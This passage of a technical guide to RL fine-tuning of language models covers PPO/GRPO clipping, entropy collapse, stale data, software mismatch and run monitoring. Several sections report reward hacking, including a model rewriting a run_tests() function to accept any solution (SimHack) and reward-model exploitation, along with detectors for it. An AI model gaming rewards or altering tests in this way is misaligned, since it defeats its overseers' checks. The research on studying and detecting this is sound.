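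Several other projects found that Clip-Higher was not enough. In *What Broke & Why*, it delayed the failure long enough to look like a fix, but the run still failed. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) switched between fixed asymmetric limits to raise and lower entropy, but the policy did not follow the planned pattern and its entropy still collapsed.

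A method in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the upper ε of the clip range during training. It starts with DAPO's limits and compares the current entropy with the initial entropy. The method raises the upper ε by 5% if entropy is too low and lowers it by 5% if entropy is too high, keeping it between 0.2 and 0.32.

Another option is to control entropy directly. In *SCOPE-RL* (2025), entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.04 under ordinary GRPO. With explicit entropy control, it ended at 0.50 when the upper side of the clip range was wider and 0.58 when the lower side was wider. If clipping had been the main influence, the wider upper side should have produced the higher entropy. An upper limit of 1.28 is a reasonable starting point, but these results are a good reason not to rely on it to prevent entropy collapse.

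### When a bad answer contains a good token

PPO's clip does not limit the update on a token that has a negative advantage and has become more likely since it was sampled. This can happen in GRPO, which gives every token in a failed answer the same negative advantage, including the correct ones. Updates on successful answers may raise the probability of one of those correct tokens from, say, 0.02 to 0.8, a ratio of 40. Because the advantage is negative, PPO's minimum then selects the unclipped product, whose gradient is proportional to the ratio. The token therefore gets a downward push 40 times as strong as it would at a ratio of 1.

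In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) identify such pushes as a cause of collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on reasoning problems using several algorithms, without a KL penalty towards a reference policy.

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| GRPO and two similar algorithms, standard clipping | Collapsed partway through training |
| GRPO without clipping | Collapsed partway through training |
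| GRPO with ratios capped at 3 when the advantage is negative | Stable |
| GRPO with a penalty on moving away from the previous policy | Stable |
| Policy gradient without ratios or clipping | No sudden collapse, but answers became trivially short |
| CPGD | Stable |

CPGD uses the logarithm of the probability ratio instead of the ratio, so a token with a ratio of 40 gets a gradient of normal size. It also clips the logarithm and adds a small penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

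In the policy gradient runs without clipping, the ratios stayed under control, but the models hacked the reward. Some answers contained little more than the tag that opens the reasoning section, which earned the formatting reward. Only about 1% of ratios hit the clip limits in this study, yet removing the clip changed the outcome, so a low clipping rate doesn't prove that the clip range is unimportant.

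*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) found that extreme ratios were rare in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The average ratio was 1.0002 and only 0.215% of tokens had ratios above 1.2, but the highest was about 40. Limiting the ratio both above and below, for positive and negative advantages alike, kept entropy at about 0.39, compared with 0.036 for GRPO. Capping only large ratios with negative advantages left entropy below 0.07. Such a cap may stop the sudden collapses that Liu and colleagues saw but still preserve little entropy.

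### Tight and loose clipping with stale data

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested clipping on extremely stale data. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with two clip ranges, generating enough answers for 1,024 updates at a time (S = 1,024).

With the standard clip limits of 0.8 and 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the range and stopped contributing to training as the policy moved away from the one that had generated the answers. Accuracy levelled off early as a result. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

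Before the loose runs collapsed, the average ratio of tokens with negative advantages dropped sharply, because the updates kept suppressing the same failed answers and no new ones arrived to replace them. To find which tokens were harmful, Tian and colleagues located the first token in a failed answer whose ratio was below 0.0001, then tried removing different tokens from that point on. Removing only the tokens with ratios below 0.0001 did not prevent the collapse, but removing the later tokens with ratios above that threshold did.

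Suppose a failed answer contains one token with a ratio of 0.0001, followed by 300 tokens with ratios near 1. The current policy would almost never generate that token, so it would almost never reach the other 300. An exact correction would also multiply their updates by 0.0001. GRPO uses only each token's own ratio, which gives those 300 tokens about 10,000 times too much weight. Clipping can't fix this, because their ratios are already near 1.

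Tian and colleagues' method, μ-GRPO, keeps the loose limits but discards any failed answer that contains a token with a ratio below 0.0001. This removed 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of math problems.

| Model | GRPO, S = 4 | GRPO, S = 1,024 | μ-GRPO, S = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
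| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

μ-GRPO roughly matched GRPO with fresh data on four models and trained about 1.5 times as fast on average. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint on the same problems, however, so a run that collapsed late could still have a good score.

The upper limit still matters for μ-GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math, limits of 3, 5 and 10 gave accuracies between 47.3% and 48.0%, but removing the limit lowered accuracy to 43.6%.

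### Using the same answers repeatedly

Splitting a batch into eight minibatches produces as many updates as making eight full passes over it, but uses each answer only once. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated passes were much riskier.

In experiments that trained 80 Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes, and most configurations had collapsed by 16. Splitting the batch into as many as 8 minibatches did not cause collapse by itself. But four passes, which were safe with an unsplit batch, could lead to collapse when the batch was split. S alone is therefore an incomplete measure of risk, and a training record should also include how many times the learner uses each answer.

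Their alternative to clipping, CFPO, maximises

$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho - 1)^2.$$

For a positive advantage, CFPO's objective is highest when the probability ratio ρ equals 1 + ε. Beyond that point, the clipped objective is flat, but CFPO's slopes downward, so its gradient pushes the ratio back down. With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, CFPO's slope is 1 at ρ = 1, zero at ρ = 1.2 and −1.5 at ρ = 1.5.

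CFPO learned more slowly at first but reached similar rewards. It mostly remained stable at 8 passes, although the untuned 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models broke down at 16. The slope of its objective also has no upper limit. For a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 40, the slope is 196 times GRPO's, so the method depends on ratios never getting that large.

The choice of objective can also affect reward hacking. Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a reward model. With a clipped objective, answers grew longer as the reward rose, and the model's score on a test of precise instruction following dropped from 59.6 to 47.0. With CFPO, length was stable and the score dropped only to 55.6. They used default settings for both, so a lower learning rate might have brought some of the same benefit to the clipped version.

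### The boundary between stable and collapsing runs

Song and colleagues varied staleness and the learning rate together. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using GRPO with ε = 0.2, β = 0.001 and no correction for stale data. Each update used eight answers to each of 256 problems. The table shows the update at which training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

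| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of S and the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run with a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Later runs with the larger model at S = 32 were also stable at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, which narrows the range where the threshold could lie.

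Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. Collapse came when the number of updates times the learning rate reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Together, the two rules give predictions for values of S that the researchers did not test:

| S | Highest rate likely to be stable | Rate likely to collapse | Expected collapse at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Update 40 |
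| 64 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Update 640 |
| 128 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | Update 1,280 |

The rule doesn't apply at S = 1, where there is no staleness and other problems limit the learning rate.

Doubling S halves the highest usable learning rate. If progress is roughly proportional to the learning rate, training then needs twice as many updates, so the larger S saves time only if each update takes less than half as long. Under this rule, heavy staleness would rarely be worthwhile without a correction like the one in μ-GRPO.

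### Why a lower learning rate may only postpone collapse

Suppose a run with S = 32 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ collapses at update 64. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ would delay the collapse to update 320, so an experimenter who saw steady improvement for 300 updates could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. A further 20% cut, to 8 × 10⁻⁸, crosses the boundary. Song and colleagues trained at that rate for about 1,400 updates without a collapse, although the timing rule predicts one at update 400.

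Song and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training. Stale data adds an error to each update, and the maximum size of the error grows with S times the learning rate. Above the boundary, the error reinforces the direction in which the policy is already moving, and the drift continues even after the generating policy gets new weights. With Adam, a steady drift moves a weight by roughly one learning rate per update. The policy fails once it has drifted a certain distance, so a lower learning rate only increases the number of updates before it fails. Below the boundary, random variation in the gradients breaks up the drift, so the distance doesn't keep growing. They did not measure the drift directly, so this remains a plausible explanation that fits the results.

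They also trained Qwen3-8B on other mathematics problems with S = 16. It collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320 with the three highest learning rates, twice as late as the timing rule for Llama predicts. With a rate of 10⁻⁷, it was still stable after about 800 updates. Collapse time was again inversely proportional to the learning rate, but the constant has to be measured for each setup. The experiment used only one value of S, so it couldn't test whether the timing is independent of staleness.

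Most configurations were run with only one seed. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter Llama model at S = 32, where all three seeds collapsed at four learning rates and remained stable at four lower ones. This consistency is reassuring for this model, but three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

The collapse times are also imprecise, because Song and colleagues recorded collapse only when the generating policy received new weights. At S = 32, a collapse recorded at update 32 could have happened at any point in the first 32 updates. Any constant between about 2.9 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ is consistent with the table once collapse times are rounded up to the next refresh.

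### Runs far beyond the boundary

The boundary of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ does not hold in other setups. DAPO trained successfully with 16 updates per round of answers and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which give a product ten times the boundary. Tian and colleagues' GRPO runs used S = 1,024 and the same learning rate, for a product 640 times the boundary. These runs learned less than runs with fresh data, but Qwen2.5-Math levelled off rather than collapsing. Llama-3.2 3B, which Song and colleagues also used, scored 18.3%, well above zero.

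Batch size may explain a little of this. In Song and colleagues' model, noisier gradients raise the boundary because they disrupt the drift. Tian and colleagues used batches one eighth as large, which should make the gradients about 2.8 times as noisy, far short of a factor of 640.

The policy the clip compares against may matter more. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) points out that training code can compute the ratio in two ways. If it compares the current policy with the one that generated the data, the clip limits the effect of staleness. If it compares the current policy with the one just before the batch, every ratio starts at 1 however old the data is, so with one update per batch the clip never acts.

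In Li and colleagues' experiments, PPO with the second kind of comparison failed completely on stale data. Song and colleagues' formula uses the first kind, but anyone applying their results should check which kind their own software uses.

### When generation and training software disagree

Even when S = 1, the training data is slightly off-policy if one program generates the answers and another computes the gradients. The two programs add numbers in different orders and may store them with different precision, so they compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

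Numerical precision is a major cause of the mismatch between generation and training. BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit number formats, but BF16 covers a wider range of values and rounds eight times more coarsely. *FP8-RL* (2026) summarises research which found that BF16 rounding errors build up as a model generates text, and that using FP16 for both generation and training substantially reduces the mismatch. However, FP16's narrower range makes overflow more likely. Generating text in an 8-bit format is faster than in a 16-bit one but increases the mismatch.

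The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token, and this can change the token's probability a lot. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They found that most were small, but that mixture-of-experts models had far more extreme ones than an ordinary network.

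The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies a token's update by its probability in the training software divided by its probability in the generation software. Yu and colleagues write this ratio as

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\delta},$$

where p is the token's probability in the training software and δ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. They found that the spread of δ hardly depends on p, but its effect on the ratio does. If e^δ is 3, a token with p = 0.01 has a ratio of 2.98, while a token with p = 0.99 has a ratio of only 1.02. A fixed cap of 2 would affect the first token and miss the second, although the error is equally unusual in both.

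Researchers proposed many corrections in 2025 and 2026:

| Correction | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 throughout | Reduces rounding error at the source | Narrower range of values |
| Routing replay | Reuses the subnetworks chosen during generation | Only for mixture-of-experts models |
| Truncated importance sampling | Caps the ratio k | Acts mainly on unlikely tokens |
| IcePop | Ignores tokens whose k is outside a fixed interval | Acts mainly on unlikely tokens |
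| KPop | Ignores tokens whose two probabilities are too far apart in KL distance | Needs a threshold chosen by hand |
| Sequence masking | Ignores whole answers based on the product of their ratios | Small errors accumulate in long answers |
| Calibrated importance sampling | Caps k more tightly for likely tokens | Needs a minimum cap to avoid reacting to rounding |
| Score centring | Subtracts the average push that the mismatch creates | Works poorly on very stale data |

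Yu and colleagues proposed calibrated importance sampling, which limits k to 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a setting unrelated to the λ in advantage estimation. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods they tested on three mixture-of-experts models. Removing the minimum cap, a small detail of the code, lowered average accuracy from 34.8% to 29.0%.

### Matching the correction to the cause

Li and colleagues separated numerical mismatch from staleness by computing each token's probability a third time, using the training software with the older weights that generated the text. With 8-bit generation, the numerical error stayed near 0.02 per token in log probability, a difference of about 2% in probability. The error from stale weights grew about 100-fold over 40 updates.

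Before training on number puzzles, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles. Training on fresh data with matching software raised this to 46.5%. In the stale runs, the generating policy kept its original weights for all 40 updates.

| Correction | 8-bit generation | Stale weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
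| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Importance sampling with centring | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| DLC | Not tested | 31.7% | 30.3% |

Score centring fully corrected the numerical error but did badly with stale weights. An error of constant size biases every update equally, whereas staleness creates a feedback loop in which each biased update makes the data staler. Importance sampling interrupts the loop only while the ratios stay fairly close to 1.

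Li and colleagues' method, DLC, centres the numerical error, clips the ratio caused by staleness, and refreshes the generating policy when the effective sample size drops below 50%. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the average squared ratio. If 90% of tokens have a ratio of 0.5 and the other 10% have a ratio of 5.5, the effective sample size is 31%, so a few tokens dominate the update.

On this small model, DLC did no better than importance sampling with centring. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, importance sampling began to fail at update 11, when the effective sample size crossed one half. DLC's refreshes prevented collapses there that the clip alone did not. Refreshing when the data becomes unreliable may be safer than refreshing on a fixed schedule.

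The numerical error may grow in longer runs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch grew with gradient noise during training, and that cutting the learning rate when answers suddenly became longer kept the mismatch under control. Li and colleagues' runs of 40 updates are too short to rule this growth out.

### An order for tuning these settings

No study has tested a complete tuning procedure, but these results suggest doing the steps in this order:

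1. Compare the two programs' token probabilities at identical weights, looking at the largest gaps as well as the average. Pass the original token numbers to the training software, because converting text back into tokens can change them. If the gaps are large, try a more precise number format before adding a correction.
2. Find a good learning rate with fresh data and one update per batch. The clip has no effect here, so any failure has another cause.
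3. Choose the smallest S that keeps the machines reasonably busy, and use each answer once. Make sure the clip compares the current policy with the one that generated the data.
4. Start with clip limits of 0.8 and 1.28 and a cap of about 3 on ratios with negative advantages. Then sweep S and the learning rate together, with learning rates a factor of two apart.
5. Choose a learning rate at least a factor of two below the lowest one that fails. If S doubles later, halve the learning rate and test again.
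6. If entropy still collapses, try a lower limit of 0.9 or control entropy directly. Loosening the clip lets more tokens contribute, so repeat part of the learning rate sweep afterwards.
7. Train the chosen configuration for the full planned length on several new seeds. Choose β in the same sweep if the reward needs a KL penalty.

Song and colleagues' two rules could reduce the compute needed for the sweep in step 4. If stability depends on the product and collapse time only on the learning rate, an unstable product should cause collapse sooner at a small S and a high learning rate. With a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, training collapsed after 320 updates at S = 32 and 160 at S = 16, so it should collapse after about 80 at S = 8. Short runs at a small S can rule out bad products early, but they rely on both rules holding in the new setup, so they can't replace the full-length runs in step 7.

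## Monitoring a run and responding to warning signs

A failing run's reward curve can look healthy until it is too late to save the run. Other measurements often show problems earlier, and most are easy to record. Each can also change during successful training, so a change doesn't always mean the run is failing.

### What to log

The table is for language models trained with PPO or GRPO. The warning times are rough because learning rates and batch sizes differ between projects.

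| Measurement | Failure it warns of | How early | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL distance from the reference | Reward hacking | Often before held-out quality falls | It also grows during useful learning |
| Entropy | Entropy collapse | Tens of steps before the reward falls | Some collapsed policies have high entropy |
| Probability ratios | Stale data, mismatched software | Sometimes only just before collapse | An average near 1 can hide extreme ratios |
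| Reward spread within groups | Vanishing advantages | When learning starts to slow | It also shrinks once the model masters the questions |
| Gradient norm (the gradient's overall size) | Numerical divergence if it spikes, vanishing advantages if it nears zero | Often only a few steps | It can look normal during reward hacking |
| Response length | Reward hacking | Sometimes before quality falls | Better reasoning can also take more tokens |
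| Held-out quality | Any failure that harms the task | Only once the harm has begun | Small test sets are noisy |

Some metrics can mislead if they are not recorded carefully. Software may report KL distance per token or per answer, and 0.5 per token adds up to 100 over a 200-token answer. It should also record the distance before multiplying by β, or raising β will look like drift. For probability ratios, the largest value and the share outside the clip range matter more than the average. Gradient norms should be recorded before any cap is applied, because the cap would hide spikes.

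Reward spread needs to be recorded separately for each part of the reward. In Wang's household game, a tiny prediction reward kept the spread of the total reward above zero even when every attempt at the task had failed.

Held-out tests need enough questions. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew to 500 samples. At a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 samples and 4 with 500. The test must also use exactly the same prompt format as training. If a model makes formatting errors only in the test, the cause may be a different prompt template.

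For simulated robots and games, feature rank and the number of dead neurons are worth adding to the list.

### The "pattern collapse" of 2023

Reward and training loss can look healthy while a policy collapses. In an early RLHF study, Zheng and colleagues found that with ordinary PPO, the reward kept rising and the training loss converged smoothly, but neither humans nor GPT-4 judged the answers correspondingly better. The model was exploiting the reward model with a few patterns of answer, which the researchers called pattern collapse.

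Three other measurements did reveal the problem. The KL distance grew, the answers became longer, and their perplexity fell, meaning the model became more certain of its own words. Perplexity is roughly e raised to the power of the entropy per token, so when entropy falls from 0.4 to 0.05, perplexity falls from about 1.5 to 1.05. The distribution of rewards also developed a long tail of unusually high scores, which would be visible in a histogram but not in an average.

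Zheng and colleagues chose these measurements by comparing good and bad policies after training, so they didn't test them as advance warnings. Early in training, length and perplexity changed similarly under every PPO variant they tried, including the stable ones. The measurements are better for spotting a serious failure than for choosing between two good runs, which Zheng and colleagues found difficult.

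### Three collapses with different causes

Verma's guide catalogues failures by their signs in the logs. Three of them are easy to confuse:

| Failure | Signs | Typical steps | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy slides from about 0.4 to below 0.05, answers in a group become identical, and KL distance spikes | 20–50 | Raise the upper clip limit to 1.28, add a small entropy bonus or lower the learning rate |
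| Vanishing advantages | Reward spread and gradient norm drop towards zero while the average reward does not | 30–80 | Use groups of at least 16 and replace questions that are too easy or too hard |
| Late collapse | Training looks stable for about 80 steps while entropy quietly falls, then fails suddenly | 80–200 | Lower the learning rate during training and stop if entropy gets too low |

Reward spread approaches zero in the first two failures. When advantages vanish, however, the answers can still vary in wording even though all are right or all are wrong. Choosing better questions may then help more than increasing exploration.

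Verma attributes late collapse to a learning rate that stays at its peak while the policy becomes more deterministic. The guide recommends a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly. Song and colleagues' timing rule suggests another reason this might work. Their Llama runs collapsed once the learning rates of all updates added up to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Over 200 updates, a constant rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ passes that total, while a cosine schedule from the same peak down to zero reaches only about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If this is why it works, the schedule might only postpone collapse, and a longer run could still fail.

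Verma recommends setting these limits before training starts: an entropy below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps, a KL distance above about 0.5, and a cap of 1.0 on the gradient norm. According to the guide, the warning signs usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. They come mainly from one practitioner's runs on one or a few GPUs, and Verma calls them starting points. The step counts also depend on the learning rate. Most importantly, we can't tell from a catalogue of failures how often successful runs cross the same limits. Ordinary GRPO runs in *SCOPE-RL* and *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* had entropies of about 0.04, so the entropy limit would have flagged them whether or not their accuracy suffered.

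False alarms matter even when a limit catches most failures. Suppose 20% of runs fail, and an entropy limit flags 90% of the failing runs and 30% of the healthy ones. Only 43% of the flagged runs would be failing. Such an alarm justifies running a held-out test immediately, but not abandoning the run.

### Detecting reward hacking with outliers

Judging answers with people or a much stronger model can be too expensive to do at every step. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper signal based on a reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers and predicts the reward from those numbers alone. During training, a penalty discourages it from keeping information that doesn't help predict human preferences.

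The detector compares the policy's answers with those of the supervised model from before RL:

1. It computes the compressed numbers for many of the supervised model's answers, and records their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each new answer, with compressed numbers z, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
3. It flags the answer if an ordinary supervised answer would be that far from the mean less than 1% of the time, assuming a bell-shaped distribution.
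4. It reports the share of flagged answers, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP.

This distance takes into account how much each number normally varies. Suppose there are two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that is 0.5 from the mean on only the first number has a D² of 0.25, well below the cut-off of 9.2, while one that is 0.5 from the mean on only the second has a D² of 25, far above it. Ordinary straight-line distance is the same for both answers, and in the researchers' comparison it separated hacked answers from normal ones poorly.

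To check the detector, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label answers as hacked if they were repetitive, overcautious or off topic. These answers were outliers for four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 15 datasets. During training with a standard reward model, the MOP was low at first and then rose sharply.

Miao and colleagues also used the MOP to choose settings for Llama2-7B. When the weight on compression was below 0.1, the MOP rose late in training. At 0.1 and above it stayed low, so they chose 0.1, which also gave the best win rate according to GPT-4. They found the same threshold for the weight on a penalty that subtracts the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. The MOP is weaker evidence there, because the penalty directly reduces the distance the MOP measures. The win rate was again best at 0.1 and is a more independent check.

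Researchers can also use the MOP to decide when to stop a run. On two sets of prompts, stopping a run with a standard reward model when the MOP indicated hacking gave a higher win rate than training to the end. Stopping early also beat training with a KL penalty, which fits the earlier evidence that early stopping can sometimes replace the penalty.

The detector has two serious limits. It works only with InfoRM's compressed numbers, since outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to hacking. It also measures how unusual an answer is, not how bad, so it might miss a false claim written in an ordinary style or flag a real improvement written in an unfamiliar one.

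### Predicting reward hacking before training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict before a run begins when reward hacking will take over. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on programming problems that contained a deliberate loophole. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but a model could write that function itself and make it accept any solution. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

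SimHack does not simulate the neural network. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other result. The starting probabilities come from 1,024 answers per problem. At every simulated step, the program picks problems in the planned order, draws random outcomes and updates the probabilities. If Δ is the change since the start in the log-odds of a hack compared with "any other result", the update is, apart from some smoothing,

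$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta + \eta\,(a\,\Delta + b),$$

where η follows the planned learning rate, and a and b depend on the outcomes just drawn. The term aΔ amplifies or weakens existing changes. The term b allows a rewarded hack on one problem to make hacks more likely on others. SimHack learns these effects from a few real runs.

The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight combinations of learning rate, problem order and number of answers per problem. They ran each combination ten times and repeatedly split those runs in half, each time using five to make a rival prediction and five to test both predictions.

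| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss when predicting early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across combinations | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Surprisingly, a simulation did better than real runs of the same configuration. The main reason is probably that onset varies so much between seeds that a median of five runs is unreliable. The two methods were almost equal in the second row, which concerns the step by which a fifth of the runs have begun hacking. That row matters more to someone who can do only one run and wants to avoid an unlucky early onset.

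At the lowest learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached onset before training ended. Excluding that case raises the average error to 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method, so SimHack is still more accurate.

In the experiments, hacking began earlier when the model generated more answers per problem, presumably because it had more chances to find a rare hack. Starting with easy problems also led to early hacking. The share of hacks before training was a poor predictor of when hacking would take over.

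Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to pick four problem orders that should delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders. One of those simpler orders was designed to put the problems most prone to hacking first, so the gain over a sensible order may be smaller.

Fitting SimHack took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so it saves compute only when there are several configurations to compare. It also requires earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a way to recognise hacks. The researchers tested two loopholes, both in programming tasks. Predicting when half of a model's answers will be hacks doesn't give a safe stopping point, because the model may already be unusable at 30%.

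### Stopping and returning to a checkpoint

The first response to a serious warning, such as an undefined loss, is to stop the run immediately. If the warning is weaker, such as a rising KL distance, researchers can first use a held-out test to check whether quality has dropped. A stopped run should stay in the record, classified by the failure rule chosen beforehand, or the failure rate will look too low.

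The next step is to go back to a checkpoint from before the first warning sign, because one from just before the reward fell may already be damaged. If Verma's estimate of the warning time is right, this could mean going back 100 steps or more, so checkpoints need to be frequent and old ones need to be kept.

Continuing from the damaged policy is risky. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, PPO collapsed permanently after a learning-rate spike. In separate measurements, training recovered immediately from a learning-rate spike or from noise in the weights, but took 113 steps to recover from distorted gradients. Whether a run recovers therefore depends on the algorithm and the type of disturbance.

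All these disturbances came 20% to 40% of the way through training, so we can't tell from these results whether early or late disturbances do more harm. Loss of plasticity is some reason to expect worse recovery late in a long PPO run. But an early collapse can also take a long time to undo, since Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had mostly recovered from its early collapse only after about 6,000 steps.

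Zhang and colleagues also looked for warning signs. A combined measure of several signals changed before performance collapsed, but no single signal was reliable for every kind of failure. They found this only by looking back at finished runs, and they don't claim that the measure can predict a collapse during training. Agreement between gradients from different minibatches dropped only after the disturbance, so it confirmed damage but gave no warning.

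### Letting an AI agent change the settings

After returning to a checkpoint, it is safest to change only one setting, because changing several makes it impossible to tell which one helped. But the Amazon system described in *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to maximize the final score, often changes three or more settings at once.

LLMZero divides training into phases. After each phase, a language model reads the logs and plots, diagnoses problems, and proposes new settings and a checkpoint to continue from. Another agent checks the current run every 15 minutes and stops it if it seems unlikely to beat the best run so far. It stopped 62% of the phases early, saving an estimated 40% to 60% of the computation.

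Qwen3-4B was trained on four tasks. For comparison, the sequence of settings that LLMZero had found on one task, a music theory test, was applied unchanged to the other three.

| Task | Before RL | Random search | Fixed sequence | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about scientific papers | 31.6% | 37.6% | 36.2% | 42.6% |
| General science | 53.6% | 55.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| Chemistry | 16.9% | 39.4% | 41.3% | 40.5% |

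The fixed sequence matched LLMZero on two of the three tasks, within the margin of error for 500 test questions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing settings in stages, whether or not anyone reads the logs. Reading the logs probably helps too. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues hid everything except the reward from the agent, and its average score fell from 61.5% to 49.5%.

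In the best sequences for the four tasks, 11 of the 13 changes improved the validation score. This is weak evidence of how often the agent's changes help in general, because the search discarded weaker sequences. The scores also don't show how often a sequence would fail on new seeds.

The music task shows that an agent can overreact. It lowered the learning rate, doubled the KL coefficient and tightened the cap on the gradient, among other changes, and the validation score fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. In the next phase it restored the learning rate and KL coefficient and widened the clip range, and the score rose to 83.0%. Because the agent changed so many settings at once, it's impossible to tell from the logs which change had kept the score down.

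### From a log to a diagnosis and a test

LLMZero's chemistry run makes a good case to work through. In the second phase, the agent widened the clip range, turned on advantage normalisation and lowered the sampling temperature. The validation score rose from 29.2% to 31.0%. The logs then contained three warning signs:

- The KL loss had risen 16-fold.
- The average answer had grown from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens, or by 40%.
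- The validation score had stopped improving.

Longer answers alone can't explain the KL increase. Even if the logged value was the sum of KL over all tokens in an answer, 40% more tokens would raise it only 1.4-fold at the same KL per token. If the longer answers had reflected better reasoning, the score should have kept rising. The policy was most likely drifting away from the reference in ways that didn't help with the task.

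After the agent raised the KL coefficient fivefold, the score rose 2.2 points to 33.2% in the next phase. That is only 11 of the 500 validation questions, and further training might have produced the same gain without the change. The wider clip range could also have caused the drift, in which case narrowing the range would be the more direct fix.

A proper test would return to the last checkpoint before the KL spike and train three versions for the same number of steps:

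| Version | Clip range | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Wide | Original |
| Stronger penalty | Wide | Five times higher |
| Narrower clip | Original | Original |

The control is essential because some collapses disappear on a rerun. All three versions should also treat the optimiser the same way. LLMZero reloads only the model's weights and resets Adam's running averages, and that reset alone could stop the drift.

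Each version needs several new seeds and a failure rule written in advance. For example, a run might count as failed if its KL distance more than quintuples while its validation score doesn't improve. Suppose each version gets five seeds, and all five control runs fail while none with the stronger penalty do. If the stronger penalty made no difference, five failures among the ten runs would all occur in the control group only 0.4% of the time. Three control failures against none would be too few to show that the stronger penalty helped.

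If the control rarely fails, the original spike was probably bad luck. If both changes prevent failure, the one that scores better on fresh questions is the natural choice. These runs all start from the same checkpoint, so they test only how to rescue the original run. Anyone who wants to reuse the new settings elsewhere should also test them by training from the beginning on several seeds, for the full planned length.
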